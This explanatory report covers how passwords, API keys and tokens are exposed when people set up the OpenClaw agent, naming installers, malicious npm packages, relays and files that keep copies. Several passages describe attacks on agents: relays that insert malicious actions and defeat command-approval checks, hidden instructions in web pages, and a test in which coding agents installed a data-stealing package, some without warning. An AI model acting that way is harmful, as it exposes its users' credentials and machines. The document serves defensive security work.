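# Credential exposure when AI agents are set up with shared passwords and API keys

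## Passwords, API keys and tokens, and what an agent asks for at setup

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as sending mail or running commands on a computer. A chatbot can draft a reply to a customer, but an agent can also open the mailbox, find the customer's message and send the reply. To do this it needs a credential, such as a password, API key, token or private key, which proves to a service that a request is allowed. Somebody usually supplies the credentials during installation, and the agent keeps them. Credential exposure means that a person outside that arrangement could have copied one.

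OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent, started by the developer Peter Steinberger, that runs on the user's own computer or server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It connects to a separate AI model, often from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and lets that model run commands and handle files. It spread quickly in early 2026. Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, from the start of February, reported that it had more than 116,000 stars (a mark of approval on the code-hosting site GitHub) and described people using it to send e-mail, summarize their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights.

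Nearly every item on that list requires a login. OpenClaw can run without outside credentials, using a model stored on the same machine and only its own web page for chat, but few people install it to use it that way. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly told the Register, in remarks quoted by Scientific American, that the value of such agents "requires punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building".

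### Five kinds of credential

The oldest way to let a program act on an account is to give it the account's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "allow this app" screens, lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than its task needs, and the owner can't limit how long that access lasts. To cut off one program, the owner must change the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password.

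OAuth avoids password sharing by issuing the program its own credential. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She approves the request after logging in at a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never sees her password. The service then receives an access token, a short-lived credential with a stated scope (the actions and data it permits). It may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope when the old ones expire.

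An API key is a cruder credential, a long string that a program sends to a service to identify the account it acts for. The owner typically copies it from the service's website and pastes it wherever the program needs it. A private key is the secret half of a mathematically linked pair. The program signs its request with the private half and the service checks the signature with the public half, so the program never sends the private key. People setting up an agent encounter private keys less often, though OpenClaw takes one for Google Chat, inside a file that identifies a "service account", which belongs to a program rather than a person.

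| Credential | Who can use a copy | What it permits | When it expires | How the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Anyone, unless the service also demands a second proof such as a phone code | Everything the account can do | When someone changes it | Change it, which cuts off every person and program that relies on it |
| API key | Usually anyone | Whatever the service attaches to the key, often full use of the account's paid features | Often never | Delete that key at the service; other keys keep working |
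| Access token | Usually anyone, until it lapses | The scope that the owner approved, or less | Soon, often after an hour | Withdraw the program's approval, or wait |
| Refresh token | Anyone, though many services also require the program's own ID and secret | New access tokens | Each service decides | Withdraw the program's approval at the service |
| Private key | Anyone with the key file; a copied request does not contain the key | Whatever the service grants to the matching public key | Often never | Remove the public key at the service |

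Most of what people paste into an agent is a bearer credential, which works for whoever holds it, from any machine. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that covers bearer tokens, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The token travels with every request, so anything that records the request may also record the token. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address because servers are so likely to log addresses.

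A token's scope limits the damage a thief can do with it. Google offers several scopes for its Calendar service, from one that lets a program "see, edit, share, and permanently delete" every calendar the user can access to one that only lets it view events. A service that follows Jones and Hardt's specification refuses a request that goes beyond the token's scope, and gives a different error for a token that has expired or that the owner has revoked. Neither error stops a thief who has a valid token and stays within its scope.

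Jones and Hardt's sample response gives an access token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, and Google says its own usually last one hour. The OAuth standard has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, takes the lack of a rule as its starting point. According to the developer guide *Refresh Tokens*, the service does not tell the program how long its refresh token will last. Some services replace the refresh token at every use, so if an old one is used again, the service can infer that somebody copied it and cancel the whole set.

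### A typical setup, in order

Installation starts when a person pastes one line into a terminal, the window for typing commands. In Codecademy's *OpenClaw Tutorial*, a beginner's walkthrough from early 2026, that line downloads and runs an install script, which identifies the operating system and opens a setup wizard. Some hosting companies rent out servers with OpenClaw already installed. Server4You's *OpenClaw Installation & Setup* covers one such template, in which the agent runs as root, the account with unlimited rights on a Linux machine. The customer still has to confirm a security notice that the agent can run commands on the server with its user's permissions, which are unlimited under root. This access would not appear in a list of the agent's keys and passwords, but it determines how much else on the machine the agent can read.

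Next comes the model provider. The person picks a company and either pastes an API key or logs in through a browser, and the wizard sends a test request to see whether a model responds. In newer versions, quick start, the default path in OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)*, first checks the machine for models already configured, logins from other AI tools, and API keys in environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs), then waits for the person to choose one. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding overview*, the Mac app on a fresh install tries usable connections in a fixed order and keeps the first that works: its own saved logins, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude command-line tool, any OpenAI or Anthropic API key it finds, and finally models on the machine itself. So the agent can receive more credentials than the setup prompts ask for, and its usage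 may be billed to a key that was saved on the laptop for another project.

The wizard also generates a token for OpenClaw's Gateway, the part that stays running, connects the model to the chat apps and tools, and serves the web page used as a control panel. The token is the default, but a person can choose a password instead. Server4You warns that anyone who has the token has administrative access to the whole installation. The Gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so a thief would also need a way onto that machine, unless the person who set up the Gateway opened it to the network. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the installer script stops before it sets up a network-facing Gateway with no authentication.

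The wizard then sets up the chat channel. For Telegram, the person messages BotFather, Telegram's own bot for creating bots, receives a token and pastes it into the wizard. Discord and Slack work similarly, while WhatsApp links by a QR code that the person scans with a phone. Telegram's *Bots* warns, "Everyone who has your token will have full control over your bot." The current wizard also asks for the owner's Telegram user ID, so that the agent accepts private messages only from people on a list. This is a good default for restricting who can give the agent orders, but it doesn't protect the token. Someone who holds the token can connect to Telegram directly, bypassing OpenClaw's list. According to SailPoint's *Telegram Bot API Key*, Telegram also has no allow list that would let the owner restrict the token to particular machines.

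The agent then asks for access to the user's accounts, mostly through skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and often code. Many skills require a credential. In Server4You's list, the GitHub skill takes a personal token, and the mail skill needs access over IMAP and SMTP, the protocols mail programs use to read and send mail. The skill for the password manager 1Password lets the agent read credentials from the user's store, so connecting that one account can give the agent access to dozens of others.

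The setup wizard's last question is whether to keep OpenClaw running in the background, and the default answer is yes. The wizard then registers the Gateway with the operating system so that it keeps running after the terminal closes. On Linux, it also tries to keep the Gateway running after the user logs out. According to Scientific American, many early users left OpenClaw running day and night on a small Mac set aside for it. Nobody is there to type passwords overnight, so every credential has to be stored where the program can read it unaided, in plain text unless the person setting it up chooses otherwise.

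The order of the setup steps varies between versions. Since version 2026.8.1, adding a chat channel has been an optional step after the first conversation. The older "classic" wizard, which is still available, sets up the model, Gateway, channels, skills and background service, in that order. The credentials are much the same in both.

### Six credentials in one shop

In an invented example, two people run a small online shop and want an agent to answer customer mail, keep the calendar and update the shop's website, whose code is on GitHub. Neither likes using a terminal, so they pay someone to install OpenClaw, and they give that person six credentials.

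| Credential | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox password, which both owners share | Read, send and delete all mail in the box | None until an owner changes it |
| Model-provider API key | Send requests to the provider's models at the shop's expense | None, unless the owners set a date |
| Chat-bot token (Telegram) | Full control of the bot: read what people send it, write as the bot, change its settings | None; it works until an owner revokes it through BotFather |
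| GitHub token (classic type) | Every repository the owner can reach, personal and in organizations | No date set; GitHub removes it after a year without use |
| Calendar refresh token (Google) | New access tokens, each good for about an hour, to see, edit, share and delete all of the owner's calendars | No fixed date; Google ends it after six months without use |
| Password to the agent's control panel | Administrative access to OpenClaw, and through it to whatever the agent can reach | None until an owner changes it |

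None of the six will expire while the agent is in regular use. GitHub's and Google's limits apply to idle tokens, and an agent that checks the calendar every morning restarts the idle period each time.

Two of the credentials in the table could have given much narrower access. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends newer, fine-grained tokens, which the owner can restrict to chosen repositories and particular permissions. But one such token cannot work across several organizations or contribute to a public project to which its owner does not belong, so an installer who wants to avoid complaints has a reason to choose a classic token instead. Organizations on GitHub can impose a maximum lifetime, and for fine-grained tokens the default is 366 days, but classic tokens have no expiration requirement, according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*.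 If the owners only needed to read the calendar, the calendar token could have carried a scope that only allows viewing events.

An owner who changes a Google password to lock everyone out may leave an agent's access to the calendar in place. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes a rule that revokes tokens with access to a user's mail, and the rule does not cover a token limited to the calendar. Unified.to (2026), a company that sells software integrations, lists other ways Google's refresh tokens stop working. For example, if the person who registered the connecting app with Google left it in "testing" status, the token expires after seven days and the agent loses access to the calendar for no visible reason.

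Once the installer finishes and everything works, the owners need to distinguish exposure, which means that someone could have copied a credential, from misuse, which means that someone used it. The installer had all six credentials, so all six are exposed to the installer, however honest that person is. The owners can establish exposure by retracing who saw what. To establish misuse, they need other evidence, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place, an unexpectedly high bill or a change to the code that neither owner made.

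A lack of such evidence doesn't rule out that a credential was copied or misused. Codecademy's tutorial skips the wizard's prompts for extra API keys. It then has the finished bot explain how to enable web search and, on the bot's advice, sends it a search-service key in an ordinary Telegram message. That leaves the key in a chat history as well as in the agent's settings. Anyone who can open the chat can copy the key without leaving a trace at the search service. The service would record only its use, as a valid request made with a valid key. Misuse of the shop's mailbox would be even harder to trace, because both owners, the agent and the installer all log in with the same password. A sign-in record gives a time and perhaps a network address, so the owners have to guess which of the four logged in.

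## Who and what receives the credentials during installation

The person the two shop owners hired could have copied their credentials, but so could other recipients, whom the owners can easily overlook because they never meet them. An install script handled whatever the hired person typed, and every package the script downloaded could run its own code. The agent may send its requests to the AI model through a third company's server. If anyone pasted a key into a chat window during setup, the chat service has a copy too.

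### The hired installer

A person who installs an agent over a remote connection sees the customer's screen and controls the keyboard, so they can copy any credential that appears and open files in the customer's account, including ones where other programs have saved logins. An installer who comes in person has the same access and can also plug in a drive. Installers often handle credentials as part of the job, logging in to GitHub, creating the token and pasting it into the wizard. Linking a chat app by QR code creates a logged-in session on the machine that displayed the code, so a customer who scans a code on the installer's laptop logs the installer in to the customer's chat account.

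ClawHub, the public catalogue of OpenClaw skills, lists a setup guide from a paid service. An automated NVIDIA scanner used in ClawHub's audit found that the guide offered remote support and led customers through connecting their chat accounts, but gave no privacy notice or instructions for handling credentials safely. The audit includes advice not to share QR sessions or app secrets with support staff. Customers who follow it have to do some of the most awkward steps alone, which may be the steps they wanted to pay for.

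In China, installing OpenClaw became a paid service within weeks. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (5 March 2026) described social media posts offering remote installation for about 300 yuan (roughly US$40) and a home or office visit for 500, with some sessions costing as much as 1,000. China Innovation Watch, citing the technology outlet TMTPost, reported that the top-selling store on the shopping site Taobao had more than 1,000 orders.

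One seller claimed to have made 260,000 yuan in a few days. The seller is the only source for this figure. It would take 520 visits at 500 yuan each, too many for one person, or about 870 remote sessions at 300 yuan each, which a busy store with several staff could manage.

A Beijing customer paid 499 yuan for a home visit from an installer with no technical background, a former internet operations worker who had seen other people's advertisements and now received several orders a day. He said most of his clients worked in film, media, finance or technology, so some of the accounts he connected probably held their employers' data. The fee covered linking OpenClaw to GitHub and to Feishu, a workplace chat app, plus a month of model usage. City News Service does not say how he supplied that usage. If it came from his own account, the customer's agent still depended on his credential after he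 left.

By 10 March people were also advertising removal. A Shanghai seller charged 299 yuan for a visit and 199 for a remote session, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026). Removal looks like a much smaller trade than installation. Cao and Jiang, in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found a seller on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu with just over ten completed removals. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) reports that users left mainly because of the cost of running the agent, and next because of security fears. Whoever removes the agent can see as much of the machine as the installer could, and deleting the program does not revoke its credentials at the services that issued them.

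No documented case has surfaced of a paid installer in this market stealing a customer's credentials, so the risk is inferred from the access installers had. Two reports come close. In the CCTV article, one buyer says an anti-fraud centre phoned five minutes after a remote installation, but the article doesn't explain why. City News Service reported that a programmer in Shenzhen received a 12,000-yuan bill three days after installing OpenClaw because someone had stolen and used his API key. The report doesn't attribute the theft to an installer or explain how the key was stolen. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance because a customer who finds a strange bill months later has little reason to connect it with the installation.

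Chinese authorities' warnings in February and March were mostly about the software. On 5 February the industry ministry warned about OpenClaw installations with default or poor settings, according to 樊 (2026), in *养龙虾”的第一批受害者出现了！有人专门花钱卸载*, a China Youth Daily roundup. On 10 March the national emergency response team for computer networks, CNCERT, called the default security settings "extremely fragile", as China Daily (2026) reported. CNCERT's warning covers web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, the agent's own mistakes, malicious add-ons and software flaws, but does not mention paid installers. Further guidelines on 22 March advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights, according to Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*.

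A notice from a Chinese university warned that when customers pay for installation, untrustworthy installers might plant malware or steal API keys.

### Install scripts and install hooks

An install script runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so it can read any file that person can read, including files unrelated to the agent. It also receives each credential typed into it, and its code determines where each one is saved.

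A script can spread credentials without any hostile purpose. ClawHub's *Install OpenClaw*, an audit of a skill that sets up the agent, describes a script that asks for an API key, saves it in a settings file and sends it to one fixed relay server as a connection test. A companion repair script makes the whole OpenClaw folder, including the files with the saved keys, readable to every account on the computer, and then runs the installation step of every plugin it finds. All 65 antivirus products that checked the skill found it clean. They look for malware, and these scripts mostly work as described.

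The script then downloads packages of code from a public registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package can include an install hook, which is code that runs automatically during installation. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), npm runs these hooks with the user's full permissions before the user starts the program, and only 2.2% of packages have one. However, the average package relies on 79 others from third parties. If hooks were spread evenly, an ordinary installation would run one or two that the user didn't know about.

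On 3 March 2026 someone uploaded an npm package that posed as an OpenClaw installer. The package installed a command that displayed convincing progress bars and then asked for the computer's password in a fake system prompt. *GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026), an analysis for the security company JFrog, found that the program copied saved browser logins, the Mac's password store, cryptocurrency wallets and the private keys that developers use to log in to servers, then gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package Posing as OpenClaw Installer Deploys RAT, Steals macOS Credentials* (2026) reports that the program also took AI agents' settings and that the package was downloaded 178 times. Each download could have exposed nearly every credential on the machine, including many that the agent would never have needed.

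People find such packages while looking for the real one. IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026) covered fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub that Bing's AI-generated search results had recommended. A technical user alerted the security company Huntress. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* described a false guide to installing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attackers had put it on a shared page on the real claude.ai site and bought a Google advertisement for it, so checking the web address would not have helped.

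Some people now have a coding agent do the installing. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested agents on setup instructions that pointed to an untrusted package source, where a substitute package carried a hook that sent data out. Anthropic's Opus model refused to install the package when the source was an outside web address, but when the source was on the same machine, it installed the package and raised the problem afterwards. Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 installed it without warning in both cases. A warning after installation comes too late because the hook has already run, and removing the package does not undo what it did. OSV's record for another npm package, openclaw-cn (*MAL-2026-3847*), includes advice to treat any computer that had it as fully compromised.

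Choosing packages carefully does not remove the risk, because a trusted package can suddenly become malicious. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for connecting programs to AI models. Both collected credentials. PyPI (2026), the registry that hosts LiteLLM, blocked the release 2 hours and 32 minutes after its upload. PyPI estimates that people and automated systems install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and that 40 to 50% of those installations fetch the newest version. By those estimates, over 100,000 installations fetched the newest version before the block. Anyone who had fixed the version number in advance would have avoided the malicious release.

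### The package recorded as MAL-2026-4441

The npm package @shadanai/openclaw, which a third party published under OpenClaw's name, put the publisher's own keys on its users' computers. *MAL-2026-4441* (2026), a record in OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, includes a description of the package's install hook from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's automated scanner.

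The hook wrote a new OpenClaw configuration containing two live keys, one for the Chinese model company Zhipu AI and one for a server on the publisher's own domain that apparently relayed model requests. Every user received both keys in plain text and could have made requests at the publisher's expense. Users also depended on the publisher, because revoking a key would have stopped every agent that relied on it.

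The same hook gave the publisher a way to control the agent. It opened OpenClaw's Gateway to the local network, overriding the default that limits it to its own machine. It also turned off the check on which device was connecting, set a fixed Gateway token that the publisher knew, and added the publisher's websites to the list of sites that could control the agent. A page on one of those sites could then send commands that the Gateway would accept as authorised. Because the agent can use every credential its owner gives it, the publisher could use those credentials through the agent without copying them. The hook also downloaded and ran the newest version of a separate package without checking its contents, so whoever controlled that package could run code on the same machines.

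OSV withdrew the record for @shadanai/openclaw on 26 May, a week after publishing it, and gave no reason. Gooding's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives Hit npm* reported that OSV retracted 157 records the same day that automated detection had produced in error. daily.dev traced the errors to a process that copied Amazon Inspector's reports into the database without human checking, and the false alarms included many AI tools. The @shadanai/openclaw record also came from Amazon Inspector, so it may have belonged to that batch, but nobody has confirmed this.

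The withdrawal casts more doubt on the word "malicious" than on the description, which identifies particular files and settings. An innocent explanation is also plausible, because the permitted websites included a separate address for each user ID. That would fit a company that ran OpenClaw for its customers and wanted its control page to work without another login. Its customers would still have given it administrative access to their agents, perhaps without knowing. An innocent explanation is harder to reconcile with a separate advisory, GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026), which reports that multiple versions of the package contained a remote-control program from the attack on axios, a popular JavaScript package, at the end of March.

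The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 accidentally left a private key in the installation package of its own OpenClaw-based assistant, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). The key secured encrypted connections, so anyone who extracted it could have intercepted users' traffic.

### Relays and chat windows

A relay is a server that forwards an agent's requests to a model provider and returns the answers. People use relays to reach many models with one account and one key. In the usual process described in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the relay issues the user a relay key. When a request arrives with that key, the relay picks one of its accounts at the provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. In this arrangement, the relay never needs the user's own provider key.

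The relay receives everything else in readable form. At each step, an agent sends the model its context, the text the model works from, including files and command output. The relay has to decrypt that text to forward it, which exposes every prompt, answer, and tool input and output. If the agent opens a settings file containing a password, the relay receives the password. The company that runs the model receives it too, as the university notice points out, so the relay adds one more recipient to an existing exposure.

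A relay can also change the model's answers. The agent carries out the actions requested in an answer and cannot tell whether the relay added any of them. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), this also defeats safeguards on the user's machine that review answers or allow only approved commands, since both depend on the answer arriving unaltered from the provider. The paper cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 relays, in which 9 (about 2%) inserted malicious actions and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials that passed through them. Most relays showed neither behaviour, but 2 adapted to avoid detection, and a relay that only kept copies of credentials would have been much harder to catch than one that used them.

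The owner of a settings file can restrict who reads it, but when somebody pastes a key into a chat message, as Codecademy's tutorial has its readers do, the key reaches the chat company and every phone or laptop where someone in the conversation is logged in. If the conversation is with the agent, the key also enters its context and travels to the model provider and any relay. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that the damage is hard to limit afterwards because the key is now in systems built to keep and retrieve text.

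### One credential, several holders

By the end of setup, several people and programs may hold the same credential, as with the shop's mailbox password, and the service that issued it usually can't tell them apart. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists services' inability to distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for among the causes of the security failures it examined. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that sharing secrets among several agents also makes it difficult to trace actions and to limit each agent to the access it needs.

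The owner also can't revoke one holder's access without cutting off the others. When the mailbox password changes, somebody has to enter the new one everywhere it is used before the mail runs again. Owners therefore have a reason to put off the change, and the installer keeps access until they make it.

A shared credential gives every holder the access that the most demanding holder needs. The agent may need permission to send mail, while the installer only needs a few minutes to check that the connection works, but if they share a password, the installer can send mail too. Separate tokens would solve this where a service offers them, but many connections don't use them yet. MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, often depend on a single long-lived key. According to figures in *Agent Authenticator*, 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP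 servers relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

People share second-factor codes along with passwords, which weakens the protection of requiring both to log in. The installer asks for the code sent to the owner's phone, and the owner reads it out. The code expires within minutes, but the session it opened can last much longer on the machine the installer used. If this happens often, the owner gets used to passing on codes and may give one to a stranger who claims to be the installer. Some services send their codes by e-mail, and an agent with access to the mailbox can read those without asking anyone.

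### When the owner trusts the installer

The risk is lower when the person installing the agent is a friend, a relative or a technician the owner has used for years. A trustworthy installer won't deliberately keep a key, and one who knows the official download page is less likely to run fake installation software than an owner who clicks on an advertisement.

Even a trustworthy installer can leak credentials through their equipment. A mailbox password that the owner sent by text message stays in the installer's message history. A screenshot of the finished setup may upload automatically to an online photo album. The installer's laptop may also already have malware on it. TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agents targeted by infostealer malware for the first time* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found such malware had taken a victim's OpenClaw settings. The malware collected as many sensitive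 files as it could find, including the agent's keys, though the attackers had not been looking for OpenClaw. An installer who keeps notes on fifty customers could lose all fifty sets of credentials that way.

An honest installer can also pick the wrong script or relay. The Beijing installer without a technical background probably couldn't check what the packages he installed did with his customers' keys, and the fake installers on GitHub fooled at least one technical user. Owners can avoid part of the problem by having the installer set up everything except the credentials and entering those themselves. That keeps the credentials off the installer's laptop and out of the message history, but any script, package or relay the installer chose will still receive them.

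## Where copies of the credentials stay after setup

Even if the shop owners enter their credentials themselves, the agent keeps copies in files on the shop's computer. Copies later end up in other files too, because programs routinely record what people type, the commands that run and earlier settings.

If one of the owners sends the shop's GitHub token to the agent in a chat message, OpenClaw saves the conversation in a local database, so the token is on the disk before the agent uses it. The agent may also write the token into its configuration file or an environment file, a plain text list of names and values that programs load when they start. If the agent reaches GitHub through an MCP server, the token also goes into the file that lists those servers. A failed request may leave the token in a log. A coding agent working on the shop's website may put the token in a command and save the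 whole command when an owner permanently approves it. A backup program copies all of these files overnight. If one of them is in the folder with the website's code, the next upload to GitHub can add it to the project's permanent history.

### OpenClaw's storage map

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the program's `.openclaw` folder may contain credentials or private data. The folder is in the home folder of the account that runs the agent.

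| Location inside `.openclaw` | What OpenClaw keeps there |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Settings, which may include the Gateway token, chat-bot tokens and details of the model provider |
| `.env` | Keys that the owner supplies as environment variables |
| `credentials` folder | Chat logins, such as the session that WhatsApp's QR code creates |
| `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Access and refresh tokens for MCP servers that use OAuth |
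| `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, one for each agent | Model-provider keys and logins, and transcripts of conversations |
| `sessions` folder, one for each agent | Older transcripts and archives |
| `auth-profiles.json`, one for each agent | Model-provider keys from older versions of OpenClaw |
| `codex-home` folder, one for each agent | Account and settings for OpenAI's Codex |
| `sandboxes` folder | Copies of files that the agent read or wrote in a sandbox, a walled-off working area |
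| `secrets.json` (optional) | Credentials that the owner has moved out of the settings file |

The shop's model-provider key goes into the agent's database. The Telegram token goes into `openclaw.json`, unless the owners put it in an environment variable or a separate file. The calendar's refresh token is in the shared database if the agent reaches the calendar through an MCP server that uses OAuth. The map doesn't list credentials that skills use, such as the mailbox password, so the owners would have to check each skill's setup instructions to find where those are stored.

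Newer versions of OpenClaw keep model keys in a SQLite database instead of a text file, and a repair command called `doctor` imports keys from the old file. The database is still an ordinary file that other programs can open. OpenClaw advises treating disk access as the trust boundary, so owners should not count on the new format to protect a key.

Transcripts are the hardest copies to keep track of because people rarely think of a conversation as a place to store a password. They can include credentials that someone pasted, the contents of files the agent opened and the output of commands it ran. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about where transcripts are stored. The storage map lists them in the agent's database, but a later passage on the same page describes separate files in the `sessions` folder, so an owner removing leftover credentials should check both. OpenClaw can also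 optionally index transcripts as memory for later conversations.

OpenClaw automatically blanks out credentials in logs and transcripts, and no setting turns this off. Owners can add their own patterns to search for. Its documentation still warns that transcripts can contain pasted credentials. This makes sense if the filter works by pattern, because it could recognize a key that starts with a provider's usual prefix but could miss the mailbox password if it looks like an ordinary word.

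Setup can leave an extra copy of a key in an `.env` file that the agent doesn't use. OpenClaw ignores model-provider keys in an `.env` file inside the agent's workspace, the folder where it does its work, because a workspace copied from a stranger could otherwise switch the agent to the stranger's account. The owner has to put these keys in the main `.openclaw` folder or supply them another way. Someone who pastes a key into the workspace file, finds that it doesn't work and then pastes it into the right file has two copies on disk, and nothing prompts them to delete the unused one.

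### What file permissions and disk encryption stop

OpenClaw recommends Linux and macOS permissions of 600 for its files and 700 for its folders. With these settings, only the owner's account can read or change the files, and only that account can list, change or enter the folders. The `doctor` command can warn about looser settings and offer to tighten them.

These settings stop other users of the same computer, and programs running under their accounts, from reading the files. They don't stop programs running under the owner's account, because the operating system grants access by account, regardless of what a program is for. An install hook in an npm package, a game and the agent itself can all read a file set to 600 if the file's owner started them. An administrator can read it too. On the hosting template that runs OpenClaw as root, 600 keeps ordinary accounts out of the agent's files,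 but the agent can open every file on the server.

File permissions are more useful when the agent has its own account, which OpenClaw recommends if other people or programs share the machine. A malicious program running under the owner's everyday account then can't open the agent's files, and the agent can't open the owner's. The agent can still read its own credentials, and preventing that requires a different arrangement, such as a credential broker.

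Disk encryption, which OpenClaw also recommends, helps protect the credentials if the computer is stolen. File permissions work only while the operating system enforces them, so a thief who moves an unencrypted disk to another machine can read everything on it. With full-disk encryption, the thief also needs the password that unlocks the disk. But the disk stays unlocked while the computer is running, and an agent that answers mail all night needs it always running, so encryption doesn't stop any program that could otherwise read the files. On many machines, somebody also has to type a password after a power cut before the agent can start again, which gives people who want an unattended agent a reason to leave encryption off.

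Neither protection applies to a copy that leaves the machine. If a backup service uploads `openclaw.json`, that copy's exposure depends on who can get into the backup account.

### MCP configuration files

When the security consultancy Trail of Bits looked at MCP software in April 2025, it found files with looser permissions than OpenClaw recommends. Its *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reports that Anthropic's Claude Desktop app kept its list of MCP servers, with any API keys they needed, in a file that every account on a Mac had permission to read. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf saved conversation logs with the same open permissions, and those logs could contain keys because some MCP software invites users to type them into the conversation. Trail of Bits does not list the permissions of the folders above these files. A closed folder would have kept other accounts out, so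 the danger on a given Mac may have been smaller than the file permissions alone suggest.

A community-made server for the design service Figma let users give it a token through the chat, then saved the token in a file that everyone could read and, on some machines, change. Trail of Bits points out that an attacker who can change the file could replace the user's token with one for the attacker's own account. The user would then unknowingly save confidential designs to that account.

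Claude Code stores its login session and most of its MCP configuration in one file in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also makes timestamped backups of configuration files and keeps the latest five. These help users recover broken settings, but a deleted key remains in the earlier backups until newer ones replace them. Another feature can copy environment files into every worktree, an extra working copy of a project that lets several agents work on it at once. The documentation's example copies two environment files and a file of API credentials, so a developer who follows it with six worktrees gets six more copies of each.

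The keychain on a Mac and its equivalent on Windows encrypt credentials automatically, and Trail of Bits considers them much better than a plain text file, even one that only its owner can read. Not every program uses them, however. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) covers 14 popular AI tools, many of which stored credentials as plain text at predictable locations in the home folder. GitHub's command-line tool uses the keychain by default, so the shop's GitHub token could be in the keychain for one program and in a text file for another.

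### How common stored keys are

The companies that have counted stored credentials all sell security products, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Their counts are still useful if it is clear what each company counted.

GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked credentials, scans public uploads to GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files in these uploads, of which GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Google API keys were the most common valid credentials, at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL database logins at 14%. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which let an agent search or read the web, made up another 34% combined. This suggests that people were following setup guides to connect agents to the internet.

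The count of 2,117 working credentials is probably too low, because many kinds of credentials, including ordinary passwords, have no automatic test. Across everything GitGuardian scans, 46% of the critical credentials had no such test. The 24,008 credentials are a small part of a much older problem, less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new credentials that GitGuardian found in public uploads during 2025. They come only from published files, and most people's MCP configuration never leaves their own computer.

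GitGuardian partly blames documentation, since popular setup guides for MCP servers often include instructions to paste a key straight into a configuration file. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser analyzed the source code, documentation and usage patterns of 19,402 MCP servers. For 9,294 of them (48%), the developers recommended storing credentials in an `.env` file. Oliveira and Fiser did not check whether users followed this advice. The other 52% were not necessarily safe, because the usual alternative was to write the key into a plain text configuration file.

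*Agent Authenticator* takes its figures on how MCP servers log in from a study by Astrix, another security company, which also found that 88% of the servers needed credentials. Like Trend Micro's study, it counts servers rather than people, so an abandoned experiment has the same weight as a server with thousands of users. The split between static keys (53%) and OAuth (8.5%) matters for leftover copies because an OAuth access token has probably expired by the time someone finds it in an old transcript, whereas an API key works until its owner revokes it.

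In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2 stole credentials from developers, and the stolen data gave a rare look at private machines. GitGuardian analyzed data from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different credentials in 294,842 places, about nine places each. Some of the repeats were probably the same key on different machines, and 59% of the machines were automated build servers, which are not much like a shop's computer. Even so, 44% of the machines held more than ten credentials.

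### Approved commands

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. Someone who has answered the same question many times may choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then saves a rule in a file named `settings.local.json` inside the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows two such rules. The first is a pattern that allows any command beginning with the words for running the project's tests. The second is an exact command that requests a list of closed issues from GitLab and includes the access token needed to get it. The command is reasonable, and the person approving it is probably thinking about whether it will do any damage, but approving it also saves the token in a plain text file, where it stays until someone deletes the rule.

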